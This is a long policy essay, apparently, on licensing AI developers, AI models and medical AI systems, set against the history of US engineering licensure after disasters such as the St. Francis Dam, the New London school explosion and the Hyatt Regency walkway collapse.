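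Wheeler's own example of a good standard was the FCC's certification of Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet limits on the radio signals it gave off. But a manufacturer cannot lawfully sell such a toy unless it meets the limits, so in practice certification is close to a product license. It differs from Altman's proposal mainly in that it applies to everyone and the manufacturer knows exactly what to measure. No comparable measurement exists for the safety of a general-purpose model.

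There are reasonable replies to the enforcement objection. Small developers can adapt an open model at home, but as Choi noted, only a handful of organizations have enough computing power to train a leading one, and their data centers are much easier to find than a pirate transmitter. A license at the training stage, as in *Frontier AI Regulation*, would also apply before there were any weights to copy. And if open models lag behind the best closed ones, licensing only the leaders would still give hospitals, banks and software companies some time to fix their weaknesses before the same capabilities became freely available.

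These replies do not work for developers in other countries. Some of the most advanced open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen, now come from Chinese companies, and the US government cannot make those companies apply for a license. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said that the American review process of 2026 "was never going to be the right tool" for such models. Wheeler's objection has therefore held up, though the models hardest to regulate belong to large foreign companies rather than to the hobbyists with laptops he imagined.

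People also disagree about whether a law should apply to the developer or the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that statutes should cover large AI developers, not particular models or their uses. This has practical advantages because a company releases new models every few months, and some dangers, such as poor security or careless internal use, arise from how the company behaves. Sharma's objection that licensing companies would concentrate talent in the few license holders would not apply to a law that only put duties on companies above a certain size. Most of the laws that legislatures have passed since 2023 impose duties of this kind and don't require a license.

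### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU's AI Act lets companies release general-purpose models without a license, but in effect requires them to register those trained with the most computation. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. The company then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and keep the model secure. It must also report serious incidents to regulators, as Axios noted in September 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

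The act requires little of any named person at a frontier company. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, but the representative can be another firm. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will require more once they apply. Before selling such a system, a company will have to assess it against the act's requirements, usually by checking its own work, and then issue a signed declaration giving the signer's name and position. The person signs on the company's behalf, needs no qualification to do so, and has no license to lose if the declaration is wrong, so the signature is only a little like an engineer's seal. Organizations that use high-risk systems must also assign people with suitable training and authority to oversee them.

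California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Companies write their own frameworks, so they can limit what those frameworks require by promising less.

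New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it in early 2026 to follow California's law more closely, but New York's is stricter in some ways. Companies have 72 hours to report a safety incident, repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies.

Neither state requires anyone to be licensed or makes a particular employee answerable for a model. SB 53 does bar companies from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger. That protection is part of what Sharma wants from a profession, but the law gives these employees no power to stop a release and no professional rule to cite if a manager tells them to carry on.

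According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed in 2026 that Congress write the requirements of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law, and then bar states from adding their own. The plan would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office in the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models.

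### The executive order of June 2026 and the restrictions that followed

The federal government came closest to licensing frontier models in the summer of 2026, without a statute. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

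The order told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on LessWrong. Developers may also work with the government to choose the trusted partners, who could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

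Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used a different power, issuing an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable's use for hacking. The company called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. It switched both models off for every customer, including Americans, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

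The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for its own security flaws, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government, according to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Weekly Inference*. The executive order had made such coordination voluntary.

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Around 20 companies got access at first. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI described the process as sharing names with the government and getting feedback, and said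 it did not want this to become the long-term default. After CAISI did more testing, OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that companies needed no permission and that the timing was entirely up to them.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration before becoming a critic of it, called this an "informal" licensing regime. He is harsher in his own essay, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), where he writes that he had expected the supposedly voluntary order to become a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. His main complaint is that nobody knows what a company must do to get approval. In his view, even the administration does not seem to know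 what precautions would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

Whether "licensing" is the right word depends on the company. For 18 days Anthropic could not lawfully offer the two models to foreigners without the government's permission, which was a licensing requirement, although for export and not for release. OpenAI had no such legal obstacle. It could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone in June and risked the Commerce Department imposing the same restriction on it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this implicit threat makes the program voluntary in name only. The argument is persuasive for the few weeks after the Anthropic order, when OpenAI could hardly have ignored the precedent. It will be weaker if companies later decline a request and face no consequences.

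Such an informal system lacks most of what makes ordinary licensing tolerable to applicants. Unlike engineers applying to a state board, AI companies had no published criteria to meet and no appeal process. The agencies finished their framework in early August but did not release it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. One source told Axios in September that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

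The framework leaves out open models, although *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials were considering adding them. Smaller and open-source labs were worried about both the exemption and the rules. They told Fortune that customters might come to prefer "government-approved" closed models (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Wheeler had predicted something similar about formal licenses, and it may be more likely to happen when only a handful of companies have seen the rules.

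Some people see the order as something to build on. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order rejects an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs, yet builds much of what such an agency would need, including a government test of what models can do. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review. Anthropic has asked for something similar, saying in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process.

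The order came after a company announced what its own model could do, and the export controls came after someone bypassed a safeguard. No accident preceded either. Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes events that only suggest greater harm to come, so the Mythos announcement may qualify. The executive branch could also act within weeks because it already had export control powers and did not need Congress. Much of what was wrong with the result came from acting that quickly when nobody had written the standards beforehand.

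### Illinois and the licensing of auditors

Illinois took a different approach in 2026 with a statute that requires AI developers to have an outside party audit them. Bramwell's *Column* (2026), on a trade site for accountants, points out that the profession the statute describes does not exist.

Someone has to decide who is qualified to audit AI developers, what auditors must examine, and how independent they must be of the company that pays them. Otherwise, developers could hire whichever consultants they like. A state that sets these rules and bars unqualified people from auditing has created a licensed profession of auditors, though the engineers who build the models would remain unlicensed. Similarly, states already reserve certain financial audits for licensed accountants.

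This would avoid some of the problems with Sharma's plan. The state would not have to define AI engineering, and it could begin with a few hundred people instead of many thousands. Auditors would also find it easier than employees to give bad news, though a developer that dislikes an audit can hire someone else next year. But an auditor usually arrives after the important choices have been made, and cannot help an engineer who wants to refuse an order in the middle of a training run.

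Several federal proposals also rely on auditors. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting of frontier models before release, either by CAISI or by private "independent verification organizations". Drafts of two federal bills, the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act, also include these organizations. If a company could not release a model until one of them had cleared it, the requirement would amount to a model license with a private examiner. The White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, also includes outside auditors.

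Ball prefers a similar remedy. According to SmarterX, his 2026 essay proposes that the government certify independent auditors, who would check whether each lab follows the safety framework it has published. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that private bodies authorized by the government certify developers who volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. That protection would give developers a strong reason to join, but a person harmed by such misuse could lose the chance to sue the developer and would depend on the certifier having done its job.

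Auditors who check a company against its own framework can find that it broke its commitments, but not that the commitments were too weak. Cihon and colleagues' warning about badly chosen criteria applies here too. Someone would eventually have to write common standards for frontier models, and writing standards is also the hardest part of licensing engineers.

### Licensing AI as a clinician

In medicine, some proposals would license the AI system itself. The FDA approves medical software under rules that suit a narrow tool from one manufacturer, such as a program that flags suspicious spots on a lung scan. But a generative AI system can do many things. One company may also have built the underlying model and another adapted it, which makes it unclear who is accountable.

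Eric Bressman and three colleagues proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025 to treat clinical AI systems more like doctors. As Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarizes the plan, an AI system would first take the equivalent of national board exams and then go through a supervised "residency" at an accredited health system. Its license would specify which tasks it could perform, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital would decide which of those tasks to allow. The system would retake updated tests every year, and a digital licensing board could put it on probation, order changes to the model, or suspend or revoke the license. A public database would list systems that the board had disciplined.

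Liability for an injury would depend on how independently the system worked. If it had a restricted license or performed a high-risk task, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable. If it worked with more autonomy, as it might on lower-risk tasks, the developer would be liable. This seems fair in principle, because a doctor who never saw the case could not have prevented the mistake. But it would also give the hospital and the developer a reason to dispute in court whether a doctor had been supervising the system, since each would want the other held liable.

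Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel set out a more detailed proposal for licensing medical AI in *JAMA* in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gave the example of an AI system providing primary care at a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The system would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and then treat a set number of patients while human clinicians reviewed its cases. Its first license might let it take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. The license would have to be renewed every year or two. A new federal office, funded by fees from developers, would run the scheme, and its certification would bind the states.

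Bergman thinks the June executive order reviews AI at the wrong level for medicine, because it covers the model, while the danger to patients depends on where and how the model is used. The same model could be safe for answering questions about a bill but unsafe for adjusting a dose of insulin. The exams have a similar weakness, since a high score shows only that a system knows medicine. Bergman himself cites a sepsis prediction tool from the health records company Epic as a warning that good results reported by a vendor do not guarantee good performance on a hospital's own patients. This is presumably why both plans add a supervised trial.

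The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, would give the license to a company instead. Its model bill for state legislatures, updated in September 2026, creates a new kind of health care provider that could diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI without a human supervising each case. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions in 2026 but did not pass them. The physician Azra Bihorac explains the terms in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). A company would start with a two-year provisional license and receive a full one when its system performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get the provisional license based on its own sworn statement.

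Under that bill, a patient who relied on the service would have a provider–patient relationship with it and could sue the company much as they might sue a clinic. The bill requires insurance, so there should be money to pay damages. But it caps non-economic damages for companies in its regulatory "sandbox", a program for trying out new services. If an AI system missed the signs of a stroke and the patient could no longer speak clearly, the patient could still recover medical bills and lost wages in full, but the cap would limit payment for the loss of speech itself. This would matter most to people with low earnings, who would recover less in lost wages. Each company would have to name a physician as medical director, but this physician would not automatically be professionally liable for what the AI does. The only person in the arrangement with a medical license would therefore face less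 risk of liability than an ordinary supervising doctor.

The bill also makes the rules hard to tighten. A state could materially restrict what AI providers may do only if two-thirds of a governor-appointed advisory board agreed, and no other licensing board could limit reliance on AI providers. The Cicero Institute presents this as protection from doctors who want to keep out competitors, which is a real risk with any professional board. Bihorac replies that the damages cap and the two-thirds rule serve AI companies' economic interests just as plainly.

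The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors and has its own interest in the outcome, published a framework in October 2026 that also uses the word "licensure". A footnote defines this as permission for an AI system to work "in a defined clinical capacity", not a license to practice medicine. The license would therefore cover a function, such as reading a certain kind of scan, and would not recognize the AI as a new type of provider. The AMA's liability brief later that month divides responsibility according to each party's authority, information, and ability to prevent the harm. Developers would answer for the design, health systems for where and how they use the AI, and physicians for the decisions over which they have meaningful control.

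An AI system cannot pay damages or feel shame at losing its license, so in each of these plans the penalties fall on people or companies. Bressman's plan would name the system on the license and divide the cost among the clinician, the hospital and the developer. The Cicero bill makes it clearer whom to sue, because a single company holds the license and owes the duty to the patient, but it limits what some patients can recover. The AMA's approach matches blame to control most closely, but an injured patient would have to work out which of three parties was at fault, and the other side would probably have most of the evidence.

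## American engineering licenses and the disasters before and after them

All 48 US states of the time passed laws to license or register engineers between 1907 and 1947. The earliest laws had more mundane origins than the disasters to which engineers often trace licensing. Most retellings cite the same two disasters, a dam failure in California and a school explosion in Texas.

### How the laws spread

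Wyoming passed the first state law in 1907 to address bad maps. By the usual account, the state engineer, Clarence Johnston, whose office granted rights to take water from streams, kept receiving applications drawn up by lawyers, notaries and other untrained people. Luna (2020), in *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, a short history for Texas civil engineers, attributes the law to applications for mining permits instead. But she also quotes the state engineer as noticing a change, after the law passed, in the "character of maps and plans" that came with permit applications. Water permits were the office's main business, so the usual account is probably right, though neither account involves an accident.

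Other states were slow to follow. Webster (1947), in *Registration of Engineers in California*, counts only three more laws by the end of 1917. Luna names Louisiana, Florida and Illinois as the next states and says they acted because their populations were growing and the public needed protection.

In some states, engineers campaigned for licensing for years without a disaster to help their case. Ohio's engineering society took up a licensing bill in about 1909, got it through the state Senate in one session, grew discouraged after repeated failures, and tried again in 1919. New Mexico's 1935 law owed most to J. H. Dorroh, a professor, according to *J. H. Dorroh and the Registration Act* in The American Surveyor. The state rewarded him with registration certificate No. 1, and he chaired the new board for its first seven years.

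States passed licensing laws faster after the First World War. In 1932, 28 states registered civil engineers, according to Rogers's *The 1928 St. Francis Dam Failure*, a field guide to the site of the California disaster. Luna counts 40 states by March 1937. Montana was the last to pass a law, in 1947, according to NSPE's *Professional Regulation*.

| Date | States with a law | Source |
|---|---|---|
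| 1907 | 1 | Webster |
| End of 1917 | 4 | Webster |
| 1932 | 28 | Rogers |
| March 1937 | 40 | Luna |
| 1947 | 48 | NSPE |

Rogers counts laws for civil engineers, while Luna counts states that regulated "some or all" engineers. Part of the jump between 1932 and 1937 may come from that difference.

### The St. Francis Dam and California's law of 1929

The St. Francis Dam, which stored water for Los Angeles in a canyon about 35 miles northwest of downtown, collapsed just before midnight on March 12, 1928, in its second year of operation. The flood ran 52 miles to the Pacific. The official death toll of 432 left out an unknown number of Mexican farm workers. William Mulholland, the city's chief water engineer, had chosen the site and directed the design. He inspected the leaking dam the day it collapsed and went home without much concern, according to *St. Francis Dam (California, 1928)*,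 a case study for dam engineers.

California's engineers had wanted a registration law for years. In 1925 both houses of the legislature passed one, but the governor never signed it. Rogers says only that the bill did not get his approval, while Webster blames a clerical error. On March 10, 1928, supporters founded the California Engineers Registration Association to press for a law. The St. Francis Dam failed two days later. By November the association had 600 members, and politicians were eager to show the public that they were doing something. A new bill became law on August 14, 1929.

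The disaster therefore sped up a measure that engineers had already gotten through the legislature once, though it is hard to say by how much. If Webster is right about the clerical error, the 1925 bill nearly became law without any disaster, and a second attempt might have succeeded by 1929 anyway. But the national societies of mining and mechanical engineers fought the 1929 bill until it was adopted, and they might have stopped it without the dam failure.

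A license would probably not have prevented the collapse. The city surveyed the site in December 1922 and started building in 1924, so even the 1925 act would have come too late for the original design. An earlier law would almost certainly have licensed Mulholland. He was self-taught, as many California engineers were, but he had built about twenty dams and a 243-mile aqueduct. The 1929 act let experienced engineers register without a written exam until the end of June 1930, and the board accepted 5,035 of the roughly 5,700 people who applied in the first year. Mulholland was among them. Although his dam had killed hundreds of people, the board registered him as civil engineer No. 2779.

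Edgar Bayley, who drew the plans under Mulholland's direction, had spent two years at a polytechnic and then taken a law degree. He had also worked on the city's water system since 1905, so he too would have had plenty of experience to show a board. A written exam might have exposed gaps in his knowledge, but the textbooks of the time disagreed about one of the most important points, the upward push of water that seeps under a dam. This force makes a dam easier to shift, yet one book that Mulholland's office consulted suggested that designers could ignore it.

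Rogers thinks many of the dam's flaws were typical of the early 1920s. He notes that engineers have unknowingly built more than 250 dams around the world against old landslides, as Mulholland did. But the case study compares his work with a 1923 textbook chapter that advised dam builders to get a geologist's report, drill deep test holes and seal the rock beneath the dam, and concludes that he fell far short of the standard of care. If that is right, a licensing board could have disciplined him for the design, but somebody would have had to complain before the dam failed. Mulholland did his own checking, and few outsiders saw the plans.

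The coroner's inquest identified this as the main problem and concluded that nobody, however eminent, should build and run a large dam without independent experts to check the work. Registration did not address that, but a new dam safety act, which took effect on the same day as the registration act, did. California had required state approval for many dams since 1917, after floods destroyed two dams near San Diego, but the 1917 law exempted cities with their own engineering departments, such as Los Angeles. (The case study calls the 1917 law a licensing law for civil engineers, apparently by mistake.) The new act ended the exemption.

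The dam safety act had results almost at once. In November 1929 the state stopped work on a dam in San Gabriel Canyon that would have been the largest in the world, after a panel of experts found that building it there would endanger life and property. By November 1931 the state engineer had inspected 827 dams and found that roughly a third needed repairs or alterations. In effect, each dam now needed a license. Under such a law, someone outside the city's water department would have had to approve the plans for St. Francis.

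The registration act made it illegal for an individual to practice civil engineering without registration. The courts soon held that an unregistered engineer's contract for engineering services was invalid. Clients could therefore refuse to pay, which gave the law some force even when no board was watching.

The same order of events recurred in California eighteen years later. On February 20, 1947, a Los Angeles factory exploded, killing at least 15 people and injuring at least 151. A man posing as a chemical engineer had been in charge of the chemicals. In July the state extended registration from civil engineers to the chemical, electrical, mechanical and petroleum branches. The bill had entered the legislature on February 3, more than two weeks before the explosion, according to Webster's article on the new law, although the article opens with the explosion, which makes it look like the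 cause. Webster credits much of the work to W. L. Chadwick, a manager at the electric company Southern California Edison who led the Los Angeles Engineers' Council.

The 1947 law would have done little about the factory. For the new branches, it protected only the titles, such as "Chemical Engineer", and set no punishment for misusing them. The man in charge of the chemicals could lawfully have kept mixing them if he stopped calling himself an engineer.

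### The New London school explosion and the Texas law of 1937

On March 18, 1937, natural gas exploded beneath a school in New London, in the East Texas oil fields, and killed nearly 300 students and teachers. The governor signed the state's Engineering Registration Act ten weeks later, on May 28. No other American licensing law followed a disaster so quickly, and the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors traces its creation to the explosion.

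The campaign for the law began before the explosion. Engineers founded the Texas Society of Professional Engineers in May 1936 and held its first state meeting that November. The society then made a "strong effort" to get a licensing bill into the next legislature, according to its *TSPE 90th Celebration*. That legislature met in January 1937 and eventually passed Senate Bill 74, according to *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*, an entry in SNAC's archival database. Judging by the bill's low number, a senator probably filed it early in the session, quite possibly before the explosion. It is unclear whether any earlier Texas legislature had considered such a bill.

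*The Texas Engineering License* (2013) reproduces a statement in which the state board later called the act "emergency legislation". The legislature passed it in a regular session, though some retellings describe an emergency one. Texas bills of the period commonly declared an emergency so they could take effect without the usual delay. There was real public pressure, however, and a nine-year-old survivor, Carolyn Jones, spoke to the legislature about safety in schools. The engineers' society was only a few months old and had two local chapters at its first meeting, so without the explosion it might well have waited several years for its law.

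A licensing requirement probably would not have applied to the people at fault. The school's architect had planned a boiler and steam heating, but the school board chose 72 gas heaters instead. Early in 1937, to save money, the board canceled its gas contract and had plumbers connect the school to a pipe carrying waste gas from the oil field. Federal investigators concluded that the connection was faulty. The gas had no smell, so nobody noticed it collecting under the building, and a spark from an electric sander probably set it off.

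SNAC notes that people at the time thought poor engineering was partly to blame. But a school board made the decision and plumbers did the work, and none of them claimed to be engineers. A law against practicing engineering without a license would have helped only if officials had treated the gas connection as engineering and required a licensed engineer to design it.

Texas also let its oil and gas regulator require companies to add a strong-smelling chemical to natural gas so that people would notice a leak. Because this requirement applied to the gas itself, it would have given the school a warning no matter who had installed the pipe. The same legislature created a licensing board for architects in the aftermath of the explosion, according to the Texas Digital Archive's *Texas Board of Architectural Examiners*. The school's architect was one of the few people involved whose plans might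 have prevented the accident.

The Texas engineering license was undemanding for a long time. Until 1992 the board assessed applicants on their education and experience and required no exam. In 1965, 28 years after the licensing law, the legislature exempted employees of private industry at industry's request. This part of the industrial exemption came too late to fit Golden's account, in which the exemption was a concession made to pass the first licensing laws.

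### How often a disaster came before a license

Luna names two of 48 states, California and Texas, where a disaster was the catalyst for licensing. Engineers in both were already campaigning for a law. States did not need a disaster of their own to license engineers, since nearly all of them did so without one.

Disasters may have had more influence than the count suggests. Luna wrote a short history and did not search the records of 48 legislatures, so she may have missed smaller failures that helped a local bill. A disaster could also have had effects in other states. Rogers says many states followed the examples of New York and California, and the St. Francis flood may have helped a bill in a state that never had a dam failure.

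A count of laws also leaves out the disasters that did not lead to a licensing law. The deadliest dam failure in American history, which caused the Johnstown Flood, happened at South Fork, Pennsylvania, in 1889. In 1911 another Pennsylvania dam, at Austin, failed and killed 78 people. Yet at the end of 1917 Pennsylvania was not among the four states with an engineering licensing law. It had responded to the Austin failure by requiring permits for dams, much as California did after the floods of 1916. The lasting response to boiler explosions, including one that killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905, was a code for designing and building boilers, which ASME first issued in 1915.

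Some laws would also have followed a disaster by coincidence. In the table, 20 states had no law in 1932, and 12 of them passed one in the next five years or so. A state without a law therefore had about a one in six chance of passing one in any given year. The true rate was probably somewhat lower, because the two counts differ in what they cover. Even so, Texas had a fair chance of licensing engineers within a few years whether or not the school exploded, and its organized campaign most likely improved the odds.

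Luna argues that California and Texas passed their laws much faster than other states, where discussion could take more than four years. For California, this depends on the starting point. Its law came 17 months after the dam failure, but four years after the first bill to pass both houses. Texas looks fast on either measure, since its engineers had organized only a year before the law.

Engineering societies tend to tell the shorter version. ASCE Texas' *New London School Explosion* moves directly from the deaths to the Texas law. The Texas society's anniversary history describes its campaign for a bill, then calls the law a response to the explosion. Rogers, an engineer writing for engineers, lists California's registration act among the direct results of the St. Francis failure, a page before he mentions the 1925 bill. The societies need not be dishonest to tell it this way. Their members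 hold the licenses, and a story about hundreds of deaths explains the value of a license much better than one about badly drawn maps. But a reader of only these accounts would not learn about Pennsylvania, or that the gas odorant and the dam permits were more direct responses to the two disasters.

### The Quebec Bridge

Canada's best-known engineering disaster happened in the same year as Wyoming's law. On August 29, 1907, the unfinished Quebec Bridge fell into the St. Lawrence River and killed 75 workers. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, had lengthened the main span, and the designers did not properly recalculate the weight of the steel. The members at the base of one arm carried much more weight than they were designed for and buckled. A royal commission blamed errors of judgment by Cooper and by Peter Szlapka, the chief designer at the Phoenix Bridge Company in Pennsylvania.

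Cooper was among the most respected bridge engineers in North America, so he would very likely have passed any licensing exam. He directed the work from New York, and a license might have helped if it had required him to supervise the job closely, as the rules on responsible charge now do. But many early laws focused on who could enter the profession.

Manitoba and Quebec had passed laws on civil engineers in the 1890s, with little effect. In 1920 six provinces, including Quebec, passed the acts that created the modern system, and Ontario followed in 1922. A gap of thirteen years is far longer than the roughly two years in which Birkland suggests looking for a focusing event's effects. By 1920 Canadian engineers were also unhappy about their pay and status after the First World War, and their national institute had drafted a model act for the provinces.

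The collapse may have made the public more willing to accept these laws, but it now serves mostly as a symbol. New Canadian engineers have worn iron rings since 1925 to remind them of their obligations, and a popular but false story holds that the first rings were made from the wreckage of the bridge.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

Missouri already licensed engineers when two walkways fell in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City on July 17, 1981. The collapse killed 114 people and injured about 200 more. It is a better test of what a license can do after an accident than the earlier disasters, because the engineers responsible for the design had licenses that the state could revoke.

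The failure began where the walkways' beams connected to the steel rods that held them up. In the original design, long rods hung from the ceiling, passed through the beams of the fourth-floor walkway and continued down to the second-floor walkway. The nut under each beam had to hold up only its own walkway. To make assembly easier, the steel fabricator proposed two shorter sets of rods, one from the ceiling to the upper walkway and another from the upper walkway to the lower one. The nuts under the upper walkway then had to support both walkways, just as a person hanging from a rope must support two people if someone below lets go of the rope and grabs their legs.

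The engineering firm approved drawings that showed the change, but nobody there calculated the new load. Federal investigators later found that even the original connection would have held only about 60% of the load the city's building code required. The changed connection could hold about half as much as the original.

Jack Gillum had sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan had managed the project for Gillum's firm. Prosecutors did not bring criminal charges. In 1984 the state licensing board filed a complaint against the two engineers and the firm. An administrative judge found gross negligence in 1985, and in January 1986 the board revoked both men's Missouri licenses and the firm's certificate of authority. A state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988.

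The engineers' main defense was that fabricators in their industry normally designed such connections. The judge and the appeals court did not accept this as an excuse, because Missouri law makes the engineer who seals a set of drawings responsible for them. The argument might have helped the engineers in a malpractice suit, where custom largely sets the standard.

Victims and their families sued the hotel's owner and other companies, and settled for at least $140 million in total. The licensing board could not have awarded them that money. But most of the suits ended without a court deciding which engineer was responsible for which failure, and companies and insurers could pay the settlements. A suit against the engineering firm alone would have left Gillum and Duncan free to seal drawings for another hotel, under the same company name or a new one.

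The board took away their right to practice in Missouri, which no insurer could restore. Its decision also created a public record of what each man should have checked, which gave other engineers a reason to look more closely at changes proposed by a fabricator. But the process was slow, and both men kept their licenses for the four and a half years between the collapse and the revocations.

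## Four recent engineering disasters and what the law then asked of engineers

Missouri could punish the Hyatt Regency engineers because it already required a license for their work. In much of industry, engineers had no license that a state could revoke. Four disasters between 2010 and 2019 happened in fields where the law required little of individual engineers. After three of them, governments either required a qualified engineer to approve a particular piece of work or promised to require it. After the fourth, the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Congress put new duties on manufacturers but did not require the designers to be licensed.

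### Deepwater Horizon and the design of oil wells

On April 20, 2010, BP lost control of an oil well it was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The resulting explosion killed 11 workers, sank the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and caused the largest oil spill in US history.

Companies already needed federal permission for each offshore well. The regulations set general requirements for the casing, the steel pipe that lines a well, and the cement that seals it in place, but did not require a licensed engineer to approve the design. Ten days after the explosion, President Obama gave the Interior Department 30 days to recommend new safety measures. In its report, the department proposed, among many other measures, that a professional engineer (PE) certify the casing and cement. On June 8, 49 days after the explosion, the department sent drilling companies a notice that included this requirement.

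BOEMRE, then the offshore drilling regulator, issued the formal rule, *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), on October 14, 177 days after the disaster. It skipped the usual public comment period and put the rule into effect immediately. A company applying for a drilling permit must include an engineer's certification that the casing and cement suit the conditions expected in the well, and that at least two independent, tested barriers will block each path by which oil or gas could escape. Plans to plug an abandoned well need a similar certification.

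A license from any US state, in any branch of engineering, is enough to certify an oil well. On paper a highway engineer could do it, though state boards can discipline engineers who work outside their competence.

BOEMRE estimated that the certificate, one of the cheaper parts of the rule, would cost the industry $6 million a year, out of $183 million for the whole rule. It expected no significant delays because several engineering firms could already do the work. The government had also suspended most deepwater drilling until the end of November. Companies that wanted to resume drilling probably had little reason to oppose the certificate.

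The regulator admitted that it did not yet fully understand why the well had failed. Early evidence suggested that BP might not have followed the industry's best practices for cementing, so it made sense to check the design. But the presidential commission on the spill later found that people on the rig had also misread a pressure test that should have warned them the cement had not sealed the well. An engineer who had certified the design weeks earlier would not have been there to read the test. Other parts of the rule addressed this failure more directly by making such tests compulsory and requiring the regulator's approval before a crew removed the heavy drilling fluid that holds back the oil.

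The executive branch pushed for the certificate and consulted engineers in government, universities and industry. After the emergency, the Federal Register's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2012) kept the requirement in the final version of the rule. A 2016 rule also required engineers to certify changes and repairs to the casing and cement, an extension NSPE had publicly supported.

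### The Merrimack Valley gas explosions

On September 13, 2018, a crew in Lawrence, Massachusetts, was replacing a cast-iron gas main with a plastic one for the utility Columbia Gas. Sensing lines attached to the old main let the regulators (the valves that control gas pressure) respond to the pressure in the neighborhood's pipes. The work plan did not mention moving these lines to the new main. When the crew disconnected the old one, the pressure inside it fell, and the regulators opened fully to make up for a shortage that did not exist. High-pressure gas flowed into a system built for low pressure. Fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings, sent 22 people to hospitals and killed an 18-year-old man, who was sitting in a car when a chimney fell on it.

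The field engineer who wrote the plan had an engineering degree but no license, and he did not yet have enough experience to take the licensing exam. He told investigators he had not looked at the drawings that showed the sensing lines. He also knew little about what would happen if the lines stopped working.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents, published its first recommendations on November 14, long before it finished its investigation. In *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018), the board pointed out that neither state law nor company policy required a PE to develop or review the plan, because the state's industrial exemption covered public utilities. The board thought a review by every department and a PE's seal would likely have caught the mistake. It recommended that Massachusetts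 end the exemption for all public utilities.

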